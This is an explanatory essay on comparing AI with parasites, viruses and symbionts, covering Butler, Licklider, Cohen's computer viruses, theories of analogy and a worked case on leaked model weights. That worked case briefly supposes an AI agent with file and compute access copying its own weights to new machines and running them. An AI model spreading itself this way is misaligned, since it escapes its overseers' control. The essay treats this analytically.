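# Comparing AI with parasites, viruses and symbionts: how to judge the analogies

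## Parasites, viruses, symbionts and the technologies compared with them

Biological analogies for technology liken a machine, a program or an AI system to a living thing or a virus. The English writer Samuel Butler published one in a newspaper in 1863, when the steam engine was advanced technology. Computer scientists have used "virus" for a kind of program since the 1980s. Richard Dawkins described ideas as "memes" that copy themselves from mind to mind. Other writers expect people and machines to merge, as a larger cell once merged with the ancestors of mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. Writers now apply the same vocabulary to chatbots and other AI systems.

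Someone who hears a technology called a virus will expect it to spread from one victim to the next, and may think of quarantine. "Parasite" suggests that users lose something, while "symbiont" usually suggests that they gain. Whether these expectations hold depends on details of the biology and the technology, most of which the everyday meanings of the words leave out.

### Kinds of symbiosis

Symbiosis is a close, lasting association between different kinds of organism. In ordinary English the word implies cooperation, but biologists usually also include harmful associations. They classify symbioses by how they affect each partner's survival and reproduction. The host is the partner whose body or resources the other uses.

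| Kind | Host | Other partner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | Gains | Gains | A fig tree and its fig wasp: the wasp carries the tree's pollen, and the wasp's larvae feed inside the fig's flowers |
| Commensalism | Little or no effect | Gains | A whale and the barnacles on its skin: the barnacles ride through water that carries their food |
| Parasitism | Loses | Gains | A person and a beef tapeworm: the worm lives in the gut and absorbs digested food |

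These labels describe a relationship in particular circumstances, so the same organism can fit different labels in the table. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* lives harmlessly in most human intestines but causes painful infections when it gets into the urinary tract. Commensalism is the hardest relationship to establish, because biologists have to show that the host is almost unaffected, and small harms, such as the drag barnacles add, are easy to miss. Biologists call a relationship endosymbiosis when one partner lives inside the other, whether or not both benefit.

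A parasite also differs from an animal that kills what it feeds on. Technology and Society's *If Technology Is a Parasite Masquerading as a Symbiont* (2019), an opinion piece on smartphones and voice assistants, uses the jewel wasp as its model. The wasp stings a cockroach in the brain, leads it into a den and lays an egg on it, and the larva then eats the cockroach alive. Biologists call such an insect a parasitoid because its development normally kills the host, whereas a tapeworm does best if its host goes on eating for years. The wasp comparison therefore implies a much grimmer outcome than the word "parasite" does.

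The word "parasite" had a human meaning before it had a biological one. *Parasite*, by Gullestad, traces it to the Greek *parasitos* ("beside the grain"), who was at first a temple assistant given free meals for his services and, from about 350 BC, a stock character in comedy who earned his dinner with flattery and stories. English writers applied the term to plants in the seventeenth century, and its use for animals became common only around the 1820s and 1830s. "Host" in the biological sense dates from an 1857 translation. Gullestad concludes that calling a person a parasite today involves two transfers of meaning, in which ideas about hospitality moved from society into biology and then returned with the authority of a science. The same is true of calling a phone app a parasite. Part of the force of the charge comes from moral disapproval of spongers, not from any measurement of harm.

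### Viruses, virulence and transmission

A virus is genetic material, either DNA or RNA, in a protein coat, sometimes with a fatty membrane around it. It cannot copy itself outside a host cell because it has no energy supply of its own and no ribosomes, the structures that all cells use to build proteins. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, gives a simplified account in which the virus injects its contents into a far larger cell and turns it into a factory for more viruses. Many viruses instead enter the cell whole, but the outcome is the same. The cell's ribosomes make viral proteins from viral instructions, and the new particles assemble inside the cell and then leave, often killing it.

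A bacterium is a cell with its own ribosomes and its own chemistry. Most bacteria need only food and suitable surroundings to divide. A few, such as *Chlamydia*, can grow only inside a host's cells, but even these build their proteins with their own ribosomes. A tapeworm is even less like a virus. It is an animal with muscles, nerves and reproductive organs, and it takes food and shelter from its host but makes its own eggs. All of these can be parasites, but they depend on the host for different things, and only the virus uses the host's machinery to copy itself.

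Virulence is the harm an infection does to its host. Modellers often narrow this to the added death rate. If uninfected animals die at a rate of 0.1 a year and infected ones at 0.3, the virulence is 0.2 a year. Virulence differs from how easily the infection spreads. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms but hardly ever passes between people, while the common cold spreads very easily and does little damage.

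Transmission is vertical when an infection or symbiont passes from parent to offspring, in the egg, in the womb or at birth. It is horizontal when it passes between hosts that are not parent and offspring, for instance through a cough, a bite or dirty water. Some infections use both routes. HIV passes between adults through sex and blood, and from mother to child during pregnancy, birth or breastfeeding. The route matters for predicting harm, because an infection or symbiont that spreads only vertically needs its host to live long enough to reproduce.

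### Models, weights, prompts, personas and agents

Most of the AI systems in these comparisons are built on language models. A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Software builds a reply by repeatedly picking one, adding it to the text and running the calculation again.

The weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that determine how this calculation goes. Developers set them by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers, at first to improve the predictions on an enormous body of text and later to make the replies more useful. The finished weights are files, so anyone with access can copy them, and many machines can run the same weights at once.

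A prompt is the text that goes into the model on a particular occasion. It may include standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far, and documents or web pages. A prompt affects what the model produces on that occasion but does not change its weights.

A persona is the character a model presents in conversation, including its name, manner and apparent opinions. It is distinct from the model that produces it, because the same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a pirate in another. A paragraph of instructions may be enough to switch between them.

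An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. A program gives the model a goal, carries out the command the model writes, such as to run code, search for a page or send a message, then adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. With the right permissions, an agent can move files, write to other people's systems or start other programs. A model can do none of these things unless a person or program acts on the text it produces.

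### Butler's machines and the people who tend them

In June 1863, while living in New Zealand, Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. It applied the theory in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to machinery. Butler argued that machines descend from simpler machines, as the watch does from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that some carry useless parts left over from an earlier type. Usefulness to people, he wrote, determines which designs continue, as natural selection does among animals and plants.

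On Butler's account, machines cannot survive without people, who feed them, repair them and help produce new ones. Butler expected people to keep doing this last job. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would be treated well because they are needed. In the terms of the table, this is a mutualism between very unequal partners, since each depends on the other for survival. Butler nevertheless ends the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine, and he adds that if such a war is already impossible, human servitude has begun.

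He expanded the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel whose narrator translates a treatise against machines from the language of an imaginary country. The treatise is more careful than the letter. In the first chapter, *The Book of the Machines*, its writer fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. In the second, *The Machines*, he responds to the objection that machines have no reproductive system. He argues that red clover has one even though it needs bumblebees to carry its pollen. The bees are part of the clover's system, and people may be part of the machines' system in the same way. He also responds to the objection that no steam engine ever made another steam engine. He says that each part of an engine has its own special breeders, and that most ants and bees leave no offspring either.

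This chapter also uses the word "parasite", but Butler's writer applies it to the human being, who may become "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". To support this, he imagines that if people lost every tool, all machine-made food and all knowledge of how to make machines, all but a few miserable survivors would die within six weeks. He therefore rejects destroying all machinery and recommends destroying as much as people can spare.

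The treatise is the best-known early comparison of machines with living things. Read on its own, it is a warning, and people still cite it as one, but Butler said he wrote it to show how far a bad analogy can mislead an intelligent reader. In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called its theory "obviously absurd" and wrote that he had put it into the novel to show "how easy it is to be plausible". In the preface he added to *Erewhon* a month later, he denied any wish to mock Darwin and presented the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name. These statements call for some caution, because Butler was addressing a scientist he admired and reviewers who had accused him of ridiculing that scientist. His preface of 1901 also mentions a second newspaper article, on machines from another point of view, which led him to a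 theory he did believe.

### Licklider's fig tree

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who worked on computing, used symbiosis as a model for something he wanted to build. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) opens with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food, and together they form a thriving partnership. Licklider uses "symbiosis" only for cooperative relationships, which the table calls mutualism.

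Licklider used the comparison with symbiosis to describe a kind of system that did not yet exist, in which two unlike partners, a person and a computer, would think together at conversational speed. At the time, a user might spend a day with a programmer and then wait a week for the computer's answer. Licklider did not count older machines that extended the human arm or eye as symbiosis, because the person supplied all the initiative. Nor did he count the large automated systems of the 1950s, in which people did the tasks that engineers had failed to automate.

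His evidence that this would help was slight, as he admitted. He recorded his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting figures into comparable form and plotting graphs. He thought machines could do most of that. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and do the clerical work in between. For engineers, this division of labour meant developing better memory, a common language and time-sharing, since a computer too fast and too costly for one person must serve many at once.

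Licklider used the fig tree only for the idea of unlike partners with complementary abilities. He supported that idea by noting that computers are fast and accurate but do one or a few operations at a time, while people are slower, error-prone and flexible. He left out reproduction and mutual need. His computer had tasks to do but gained nothing from the partnership, and people in 1960 could survive without it. These omissions do little harm to a design aim, because the engineering requirements would stand without the opening paragraph about figs. Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and guessed that the cooperative period might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

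### Cohen's computer virus

On 3 November 1983, Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thought of a program that would copy itself into other programs. He later told USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, that he saw at once that it would spread like a disease. His teacher Leonard Adleman suggested calling it a virus. Fiction writers had already used the word for unwanted code. Spafford traces this use to David Gerrold's stories of the early 1970s, and DShield's *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* traces it to a 1970 story by Gregory Benford. Self-copying programs of this type were also circulating on Apple II computers before Cohen's, but Cohen contributed a definition and experiments.

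*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of work Cohen first wrote up in 1984, defines a virus as a program that alters other programs so that each carries a copy of it, which may differ somewhat from the original. Cohen's sample virus searches the files for a program that lacks a certain marker at the start, and writes itself, marker included, onto the front of that program. It then checks whether some condition holds, such as a date, and if so does whatever damage its author chose. Finally, it lets the original program run, so the user notices nothing. When another user runs the infected program, the virus uses that user's permissions to infect that user's files.

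A computer virus resembles a biological one fairly closely in that its code does nothing until something else runs it, just as viral genes do nothing until a cell reads them. Cohen's definition of a computer virus does not require harm. It includes a virus he describes that asks permission, compresses the programs it infects and saves over half of the space they take up.

*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports the first trials, which took place on a shared Unix computer with the administrators' consent. Cohen hid the virus in a new program for displaying files and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five attacks, he gained all rights over the system within an hour, and the average time was under 30 minutes. Later measurements on two machines showed that a few accounts did most of the program sharing. On one machine, a virus would reach 160 users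 on average if it started from a system account, compared with 24 if it started from an ordinary user's account. Cohen proposed protecting the accounts that shared the most, and suggested that protecting a few "social" individuals might also slow biological diseases.

Cohen used the comparison to isolate a property, infection, that he could then reason about without further help from biology. He reached the main results in the 1987 paper this way. If users share programs freely and can pass on what they receive, an infection can reach everyone connected by any chain of sharing. He also showed that no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is a virus.

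It was harder to settle which programs count as viruses. Cohen excludes worms, programs that travel through a network by themselves, because they do not modify other programs. Spafford agrees about worms but objects that Cohen's formal, mathematical definition covers anything that can reproduce itself, and so would count compilers, text editors and ordinary file-transfer programs as viruses. He prefers to define a virus as code that reproduces at least partly automatically and moves between systems by attaching itself to other things that move, such as programs or disks. Popular usage was much looser than either definition. Spafford complains that by 1994 the press was calling nearly all malicious software a virus, and users were blaming viruses for faults that more often than not came from their own mistakes.

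## How to test an analogy before relying on it

Cohen's comparison of programs with viruses led to sound results, while Butler offered his treatise on machines as an example of a bad analogy. Both compared technology with biology, so subject matter alone is not enough to judge an analogy. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to work out what makes an analogy trustworthy, mostly using examples from physics and mathematics.

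The source of an analogy is the better-known thing it starts from, and the target is the thing someone wants to explain with it. When Adleman called Cohen's program a virus, the biological virus was the source and the program was the target. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target. Someone arguing from analogy starts with known similarities between the two, notes that the source has a further feature, and concludes that the target plausibly has it too.

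That conclusion can be false even when all the similarities are real. Paul Bartha's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for such arguments. Counting similarities doesn't work as a rule. For example, matching in colour among swans follows the same logic as matching in length among lines. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would expect lines of the same length to do so.

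### Similarity across, cause within

In her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables, with the source in one column and the target in the other. She called the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations. Vertical relations hold between the items within a column, and Hesse wanted them to be causal.

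In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because they resemble the Earth. His argument fits Hesse's layout, shown here with an added modern row for oceans and an added column of labels.

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun | Positive |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis | Positive |
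| Has oceans | Has none today | Negative |
| Supports life | Unknown | Neutral |

The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced the labels in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Someone who argues from analogy picks one of these features, in this case life, and predicts that the target shares it.

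Reid's horizontal relations are correct, but his vertical ones are weak. Orbiting a star and turning on an axis do not by themselves produce life, and Mercury does both but shows no sign of life. Reid concluded only that it was "not unreasonable to think" there was life on other planets, which is about as much as the similarities he listed can support.

Hesse required a causal relation between the known similarities and the predicted one. She also rejected an analogy once someone had shown that the target lacked an essential property of the source. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction with the help of an analogy with flowing fluid. The amount of fluid stays the same as it flows, which is central to the theory of fluids. Physicists later discovered that the amount of heat does not stay the same, so by Hesse's standard the analogy became unacceptable.

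The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Metal points attracted the laboratory fluid, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that connected the twelve features with attraction to metal points, but the list still gave him good reason to call for an experiment, as he did.

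Whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. A computer virus has no protein coat, and a biological virus cannot infect a new cell without one. That difference would defeat an argument that soap destroys computer viruses, since soap works by breaking up the outer layer of some biological ones. It does not affect Cohen's argument that an infection can reach everyone connected by a chain of sharing. A list of differences between AI and living things therefore cannot be used to judge an analogy until someone states the conclusion the analogy is meant to support.

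### Connected relations over shared features

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), a paper on how people understand analogies, the psychologist Dedre Gentner compares a battery to a reservoir. The analogy works because both store energy and release it to power something else. Nobody would defend it by noting that both may be cylindrical, or attack it by pointing out that most reservoirs are much larger.

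Gentner distinguishes attributes, which belong to one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Some relations connect other relations, as in "the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve". In her account, people who interpret an analogy drop the attributes, try to keep the relations, and favour relations that belong to a connected system. She calls this preference the systematicity principle.

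Gentner's main example is the old comparison of the atom with the solar system. The sun is hotter and more massive than a planet, but people infer only that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, not that it is hotter. They do this because mass belongs to a system with distance, attraction and orbit, in which a change to one part changes the others. If the attraction between sun and planet weakened, for example, the distance between them would grow. The equations for the solar system and the atom have the same form, with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and temperature appears in neither. When two things share attributes but no relations, as a sunflower and the sun do, Gentner calls the comparison a mere-appearance match and argues that it can explain little.

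Experiments support this as an account of how people think. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults mostly leave attributes out when they interpret analogies, and judge an analogy more apt and sound when it shares a connected system of relations. These findings concern what people find convincing, however, and a convincing analogy can still lead to a false conclusion. For example, comparing the atom to the solar system suggests that electrons travel in planet-like orbits, an idea physicists gave up long ago.

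A closer match can even weaken an argument. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay cited the microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes to argue that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less then than it does now. But cold makes life harder, so the case for life is stronger for ancient Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that we need to know whether each shared factor helps or hinders the result.

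People also tend to think first of a comparison that looks similar rather than the most useful one, which is a reason to check the first comparison before relying on it. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a study by Trench and Minervino in which people argued for a course of action in a made-up situation. Each situation had the same underlying structure as the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of participants used the film in their argument, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. Experts are better at recalling cases that share only the structure.

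### Stating the link and looking for it in the target

Bartha's method starts with the vertical relations. The person making the argument must state the link in the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature. This link, which Bartha calls the prior association, may be a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong statistical connection. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same link could hold in the target, a requirement he calls the potential for generalization.

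Bartha (2020) illustrates this with rectangles and boxes in *Norton's material theory of analogy*. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given total edge length. The link in the source is a proof. If two adjacent sides of a rectangle have lengths *x* and *c* − *x*, where *c* is constant, the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). Calculus shows that this is largest when *x* is half of *c*, which makes the rectangle a square. The proof depends on a formula for the area, a fixed perimeter and a theorem about maximum values, features that Bartha calls the critical factors. A box has a formula for its volume, a fixed total edge length and a corresponding theorem for two variables, so the guess about cubes is worth pursuing.

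The method requires that at least one critical factor have a known counterpart in the target, and that none be known to lack one. The argument can survive uncertainty about whether a critical factor has a counterpart. It can also survive a striking difference in a feature that the link does not depend on. Bartha imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting the analogy to a polite but sceptical critic, who tries to find a critical factor that is missing from the target. If the critic fails, the analogy has shown only that the conclusion is worth investigating. People who use an analogy to argue for a policy usually want it to show much more.

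John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that criteria like these are enough, because someone always has to add judgement about the particular case. He thinks a good analogy rests on a fact that is true of both source and target. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, mountain peaks catch the sun before the plains do, so he concluded that the moon had mountains. The argument works because sunlight travels in straight lines and shadows form in the same way in both places.

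Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists and that Norton's account suits Galileo well. But he objects that investigators often use an analogy before they know whether a shared fact exists. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms might give off light as a tuning fork gives off sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the light's frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behaved like tuning forks. The approach eventually failed, but it gave them something definite to look for. Norton's advice is most useful when the shared fact is already known, because one can then state the fact and drop the comparison.

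### Six questions to put to an analogy

Put together, these accounts give a procedure that works for comparisons between biology and technology. It consists of six questions.

1. What is the analogy for: illustrating an idea, suggesting a hypothesis, or supporting a conclusion?
2. What in the source corresponds to what in the target?
3. Which causal link in the source carries the inference?
4. Which disanalogy would break that link?
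5. What does the analogy predict that a rival description does not?
6. Does a direct model of the target already do better?

The first step is to identify the analogy's purpose, because that determines how much the analogy has to prove. Licklider's fig tree only illustrated an engineering aim, so it had little to prove. Darwin used the breeding of farm animals to suggest a hypothesis. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that the analogy made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he then tested whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. At the other extreme, engineers have predicted the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, which they could do because the same equations govern both. Few comparisons with living things come close to that standard.

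Writing down the correspondences often shows that the speaker has not chosen any. In "AI is like a virus", "AI" could refer to a file of weights, a prompt, a persona or an agent, and the host could be a computer, a user or a company. Each combination gives a different argument. The choice also has to stay the same throughout. If someone uses "host" to mean a data centre when arguing that AI spreads, and a lonely user when arguing that it does harm, the two halves of the argument are about different things. Gentner therefore requires one-to-one correspondences. She also requires that an inference not contradict what people already know about the target.

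The questions about the causal link and the disanalogy come from Hesse and Bartha. They belong together because naming the link shows both the critic and the advocate of an analogy which differences would matter, so they can look for them. If nobody has named the link, the critic can only list differences, and the advocate can dismiss each one as unimportant.

A comparison can pass all these tests and still add nothing, because a plainer description fits the known facts equally well. Suppose a new app gains users quickly. People who call it an infection and people who call it a fashion both expect rapid growth at first. We have a reason to prefer one description only if we can test a prediction on which they disagree, such as whether people who have never met a user will take up the app.

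The last question concerns models, which the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones distinguishes from analogies. People judge a model by how well it accounts for the data, rather than by the similarity between source and target that they look for in an analogy. Cohen's measurements of program sharing gave him a direct model of his target, and he could not have replaced them with knowledge about influenza.

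### A worked case: leaked weights and an escaped virus

One example is the claim that leaked model weights are like a virus escaping from a laboratory. "Leaked" here means that someone has copied a company's weights without permission and posted them online. People who make this comparison usually conclude that nobody can recall the weights and that the weights will spread by themselves. The table lists these two conclusions separately because they depend on different links.

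| Question | "Nobody can recall it" | "It will spread by itself" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To support a conclusion | To support a conclusion |
| Correspondences | Virus: the weights. Laboratory: the company's servers. Infected people: computers that hold a copy | The same, except that each computer must also produce and pass on new copies unprompted |
| Causal link in the source | Copies multiply in places that the laboratory cannot find or control | Infected cells make new virus particles without anyone deciding that they should |
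| Disanalogy that would break it | Copies that are expensive to make, easy to trace or useless away from the company's servers. An ordinary file of weights is none of these | Weights on a disk do nothing until a person or an agent runs them. This is true of every file of weights |
| Prediction that a rival, "leaked document", does not share | None: a leaked document is just as hard to recall | The number of copies grows even where nobody wants the file |
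| Direct model | Cheap copying onto many private disks | The number of people with the hardware, the skill and a reason to copy or run it |
| Result | The inference holds | The inference does not follow |

The first inference holds because models are easy to copy. A model the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes if each weight uses 16 bits, so it fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original intact, and the company has no list of the people who have done so. A court can order a website to remove the file, but copies on drives that nobody knows about will remain.

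Leaked weights are harder to contain than an escaped virus. When workers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS in 2004, health officials traced and isolated the people they had met, and the outbreak ended after nine cases. The virus could persist only by infecting new people, since those infected either recovered or died. A file can sit on a disk for years and still be run. So the conclusion is true, but it follows from how digital files work and depends very little on virology. A comparison with a leaked document would have led to it just as well.

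The second inference is the one that really depends on the comparison with a virus, and it fails. An infected person makes more virus and breathes it out without choosing to. With weights, someone has to decide to download them, find a powerful enough computer, set up the software and start it. Even then the model only produces text, which does not copy the file. The number of copies can still rise fast if many people make these decisions in the same week. But unlike an epidemic, this growth depends on people wanting the model, so it should level off when they lose interest, for instance because a better one is available for free.

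An agent could replace the person in this chain. If it had access to the weights, permission to move files and control of suitable computers, it could copy the weights to a new machine and start them there. Each new copy would need the same access to do this again. Under those conditions, "it will spread by itself" would be a reasonable hypothesis about that agent. Supporting it would require evidence of the agent's permissions and abilities, which a person leaking a file does not provide.

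If nobody can recall leaked weights, a company should spend its money on preventing the leak. If the weights do not spread by themselves, someone can still intervene after a leak by acting on people and computing power. Comparisons with laboratory biosafety treat escape and self-sustaining spread as one danger, but for weights they are separate.

### Objections to analogies about AI

Some critics think AI is too new for this sort of care to help much. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak surveys the popular comparisons and argues that modern AI is a fundamentally new kind of thing and that no single metaphor captures all of its essential elements. He often uses metaphors in teaching, but he objects to articles for the general public that claim AI is just like something familiar and that its effects must therefore be familiar too.

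One of Barak's examples is the "stochastic parrot", a name that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave to language models because they stitch together pieces of language according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Barak accepts that this is literally true of what training rewards. He compares the 13-billion-weight and 175-billion-weight versions of GPT-3. The larger version is only slightly better at parroting. Roughly speaking, it guesses the next piece of text correctly 17.7 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent. But its accuracy in three-digit subtraction is 94.2 per cent, up from 9.2 per cent. Anyone who inferred from the metaphor that slightly better parroting brings only slightly better abilities would have been badly wrong. These figures don't show whether a language model understands anything, which is a separate inference from the same metaphor.

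Barak also discusses an article by the writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed copy that has lost detail. Chiang asked what use such a copy is to people who still have the original. Barak replies that 100 million people were already using ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the copy is useful, but Chiang's description could still be accurate. A compressed copy can be useful if people want it for a different purpose than the original, and many users wanted an assistant that could explain or rewrite a text.

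Barak also criticizes a comparison he likes. He thinks human learning is a better metaphor than ordinary statistics for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Students do better when they start with easy material and move on to harder material, so the metaphor led him to expect that ordering training data this way would be very useful. When he wrote, he had seen no convincing demonstration that it was. He advises saying only that a particular aspect of AI, or a particular type of system used in a particular way, is like something else.

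In 2024, critics in debates about AI risk made the broader complaint that analogies regularly pass for arguments. A listener who hears that advanced AI will be like an alien species, a summoned demon or an engineered virus comes away with a detailed picture of how it will behave. That picture seems to come from a worked-out model of AI, but nobody has supplied one. The critics also objected to how people choose their comparisons. Those who fear AI liken it to a chimpanzee raised by humans, which may be charming when young and later maul its owner. But humans also raise golden retrievers, which hardly ever maul their owners. To estimate how likely the bad outcome is, someone would have to collect all the relevant cases, including the retrievers, and count how many ended badly. The critics accepted analogies as a way to explain ideas, but otherwise wanted direct arguments about AI.

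One reply was that critics should judge an analogy by the point it is used to make in context. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings. Fields differ from strings in most ways, but the comparison is good because it concerns only how waves travel. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether AI is on the whole more like an alien or a dog. The chimpanzee analogy shows that good behaviour early on does not guarantee good behaviour later, and a single case is enough to show that. It does not show that AI will probably turn on people, but critics should attack it only if someone uses it to make that claim.

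Others doubted that anyone can do without analogies. A writer who avoids them may still describe future AI systems as being born into society and growing up among people. Readers will then think of children and expect the same things of AI systems, without seeing a comparison they could question. If the writer makes the analogy openly, readers can at least see where the writer's expectations come from. Counting cases is also difficult because people disagree about which cases to include. They have to judge similarity again to decide whether wolves, toasters or corporations belong in the count along with the chimpanzees and retrievers.

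The first reply is right about how to judge an analogy, and the six questions follow it by testing one inference at a time. But it assumes that the speaker has a definite point and that the listener takes away only that point. The critics' complaint is largely about listeners, and experiments on metaphor are the place to look for evidence about them. A speaker can lower the risk of listeners inferring too much by stating the comparison's limit along with it. In the case of the leak, the speaker could say that the company can't call back its weights, just as a laboratory can't call back a virus that has got into a city, but that the weights, unlike the virus, will do nothing until someone runs them.

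## Identifying what copies itself and who the host is

Leaked weights do not spread like a virus, because a file of weights does not copy itself. The question of whether something copies itself also applies to broader claims that machines evolve, that ideas infect minds, or that AI systems will become selfish because selection favours selfishness. These claims apply predictions from evolutionary biology to things that are not organisms, and the predictions follow only if those things reproduce in the way evolution requires. Anyone who makes such a claim therefore has to say what is being copied and whose resources are used to copy it.

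### What natural selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, without mentioning genes in any of them. Individuals in a population must differ, different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness must be heritable, so that parents who contribute a lot to future generations tend to have offspring who do the same. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. In Lewontin's 1985 restatement, which Godfrey-Smith quotes in a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the heredity condition is that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

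Suppose a computer holds 100 programs, half of them fast and half slow. Each fast program makes two copies of itself before the computer deletes it, and each slow one makes one. If the copies are like their originals, the next generation has 100 fast programs and 50 slow ones, so the fast share rises from a half to two thirds. The mix would stay the same if all the programs were equally fast, or if speed made no difference to the number of copies. If speed were not inherited and each copy came out fast or slow at random, about half the new programs would be fast, however many copies the fast originals made.

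The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, expresses this for any trait:

Change in the average of *z* = cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*

*z* is the trait (1 for a fast program, 0 for a slow one), *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, *W* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and the average of its copies. The first term measures selection, and the second measures how the trait changes in copying. In the example, the selection term is one sixth. Faithful copying makes the second term zero, and random copying makes it minus one sixth, which cancels the gain from selection.

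Making many copies is therefore not enough for a program to adapt. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical paper on AI and evolution, point out that most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutation. Such a virus can infect a million machines without changing, and it adapts only if a programmer rewrites it.

Populations can also meet the conditions strongly or weakly. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith separated clear-cut cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. In the clear-cut cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes usually have small effects on success, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Such populations produce intricate adaptations, such as a tapeworm's hooks and suckers. Someone who predicts equally intricate adaptations for a technology needs to show more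 than Lewontin's minimum conditions.

A replicator is anything that is copied and passes its variations on to the copies. The thing that succeeds or fails in the world may be something else. Genes are replicators, for example, but the whole animal finds food or starves. The philosopher David Hull called the animal in this role an interactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains an interactor as something that meets its environment as a cohesive whole and so affects which replicators multiply. For an AI system, the weights might be the replicator and the running agent the interactor. The host would be a third thing, such as the computer or the user.

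### Five candidates

People who say that a technology copies itself may mean any of the things in this table.

| What passes on | Who or what makes the copy | Fidelity | Source of new variants | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code: the instructions of a virus like Cohen's | The code itself, when someone runs an infected program | Normally exact | Mostly the programmer, though some viruses alter their own code | The computer that runs it |
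| Model weights: a file of numbers | People and companies, or an agent with the right access | Normally exact | Developers who train the model further | The computers that store and run the file |
| Prompt text: a string of words | People who paste it, or models that write it out again | Exact when pasted, loose when reworded | People's edits and models' rewording | The model that processes it and the person who passes it on |
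| Product designs: features and methods | Engineers who revise their own product or imitate a rival's | Loose | Mostly deliberate redesign | The company that pays for the work |
| Ideas: beliefs, tunes, habits | People who hear, read or watch | Close for a memorised verse, loose for gossip | Slips of memory, reinterpretation and invention | The person who holds the idea |

Very faithful copying can hinder evolution. Cells repair nearly all the mistakes they make when copying DNA, but about one per ten billion base pairs may remain, according to a figure that Boudry and Friederich quote. Over many generations, these errors provide variation for selection to act on. Computers check files for errors, so a copy of a model's weights is usually identical to the original. New versions appear because developers train the model further, usually with a purpose in mind. Weights therefore have strong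 heredity but little unplanned variation, unlike ideas, which vary constantly and may not keep their form for long.

The replicator normally starts its own copying only in the row for program code. In the other rows, a person usually does the copying. That person may be a host, whose time and money the replicator uses up, but also acts as a breeder, who decides which versions continue.

### Memes and viruses of the mind

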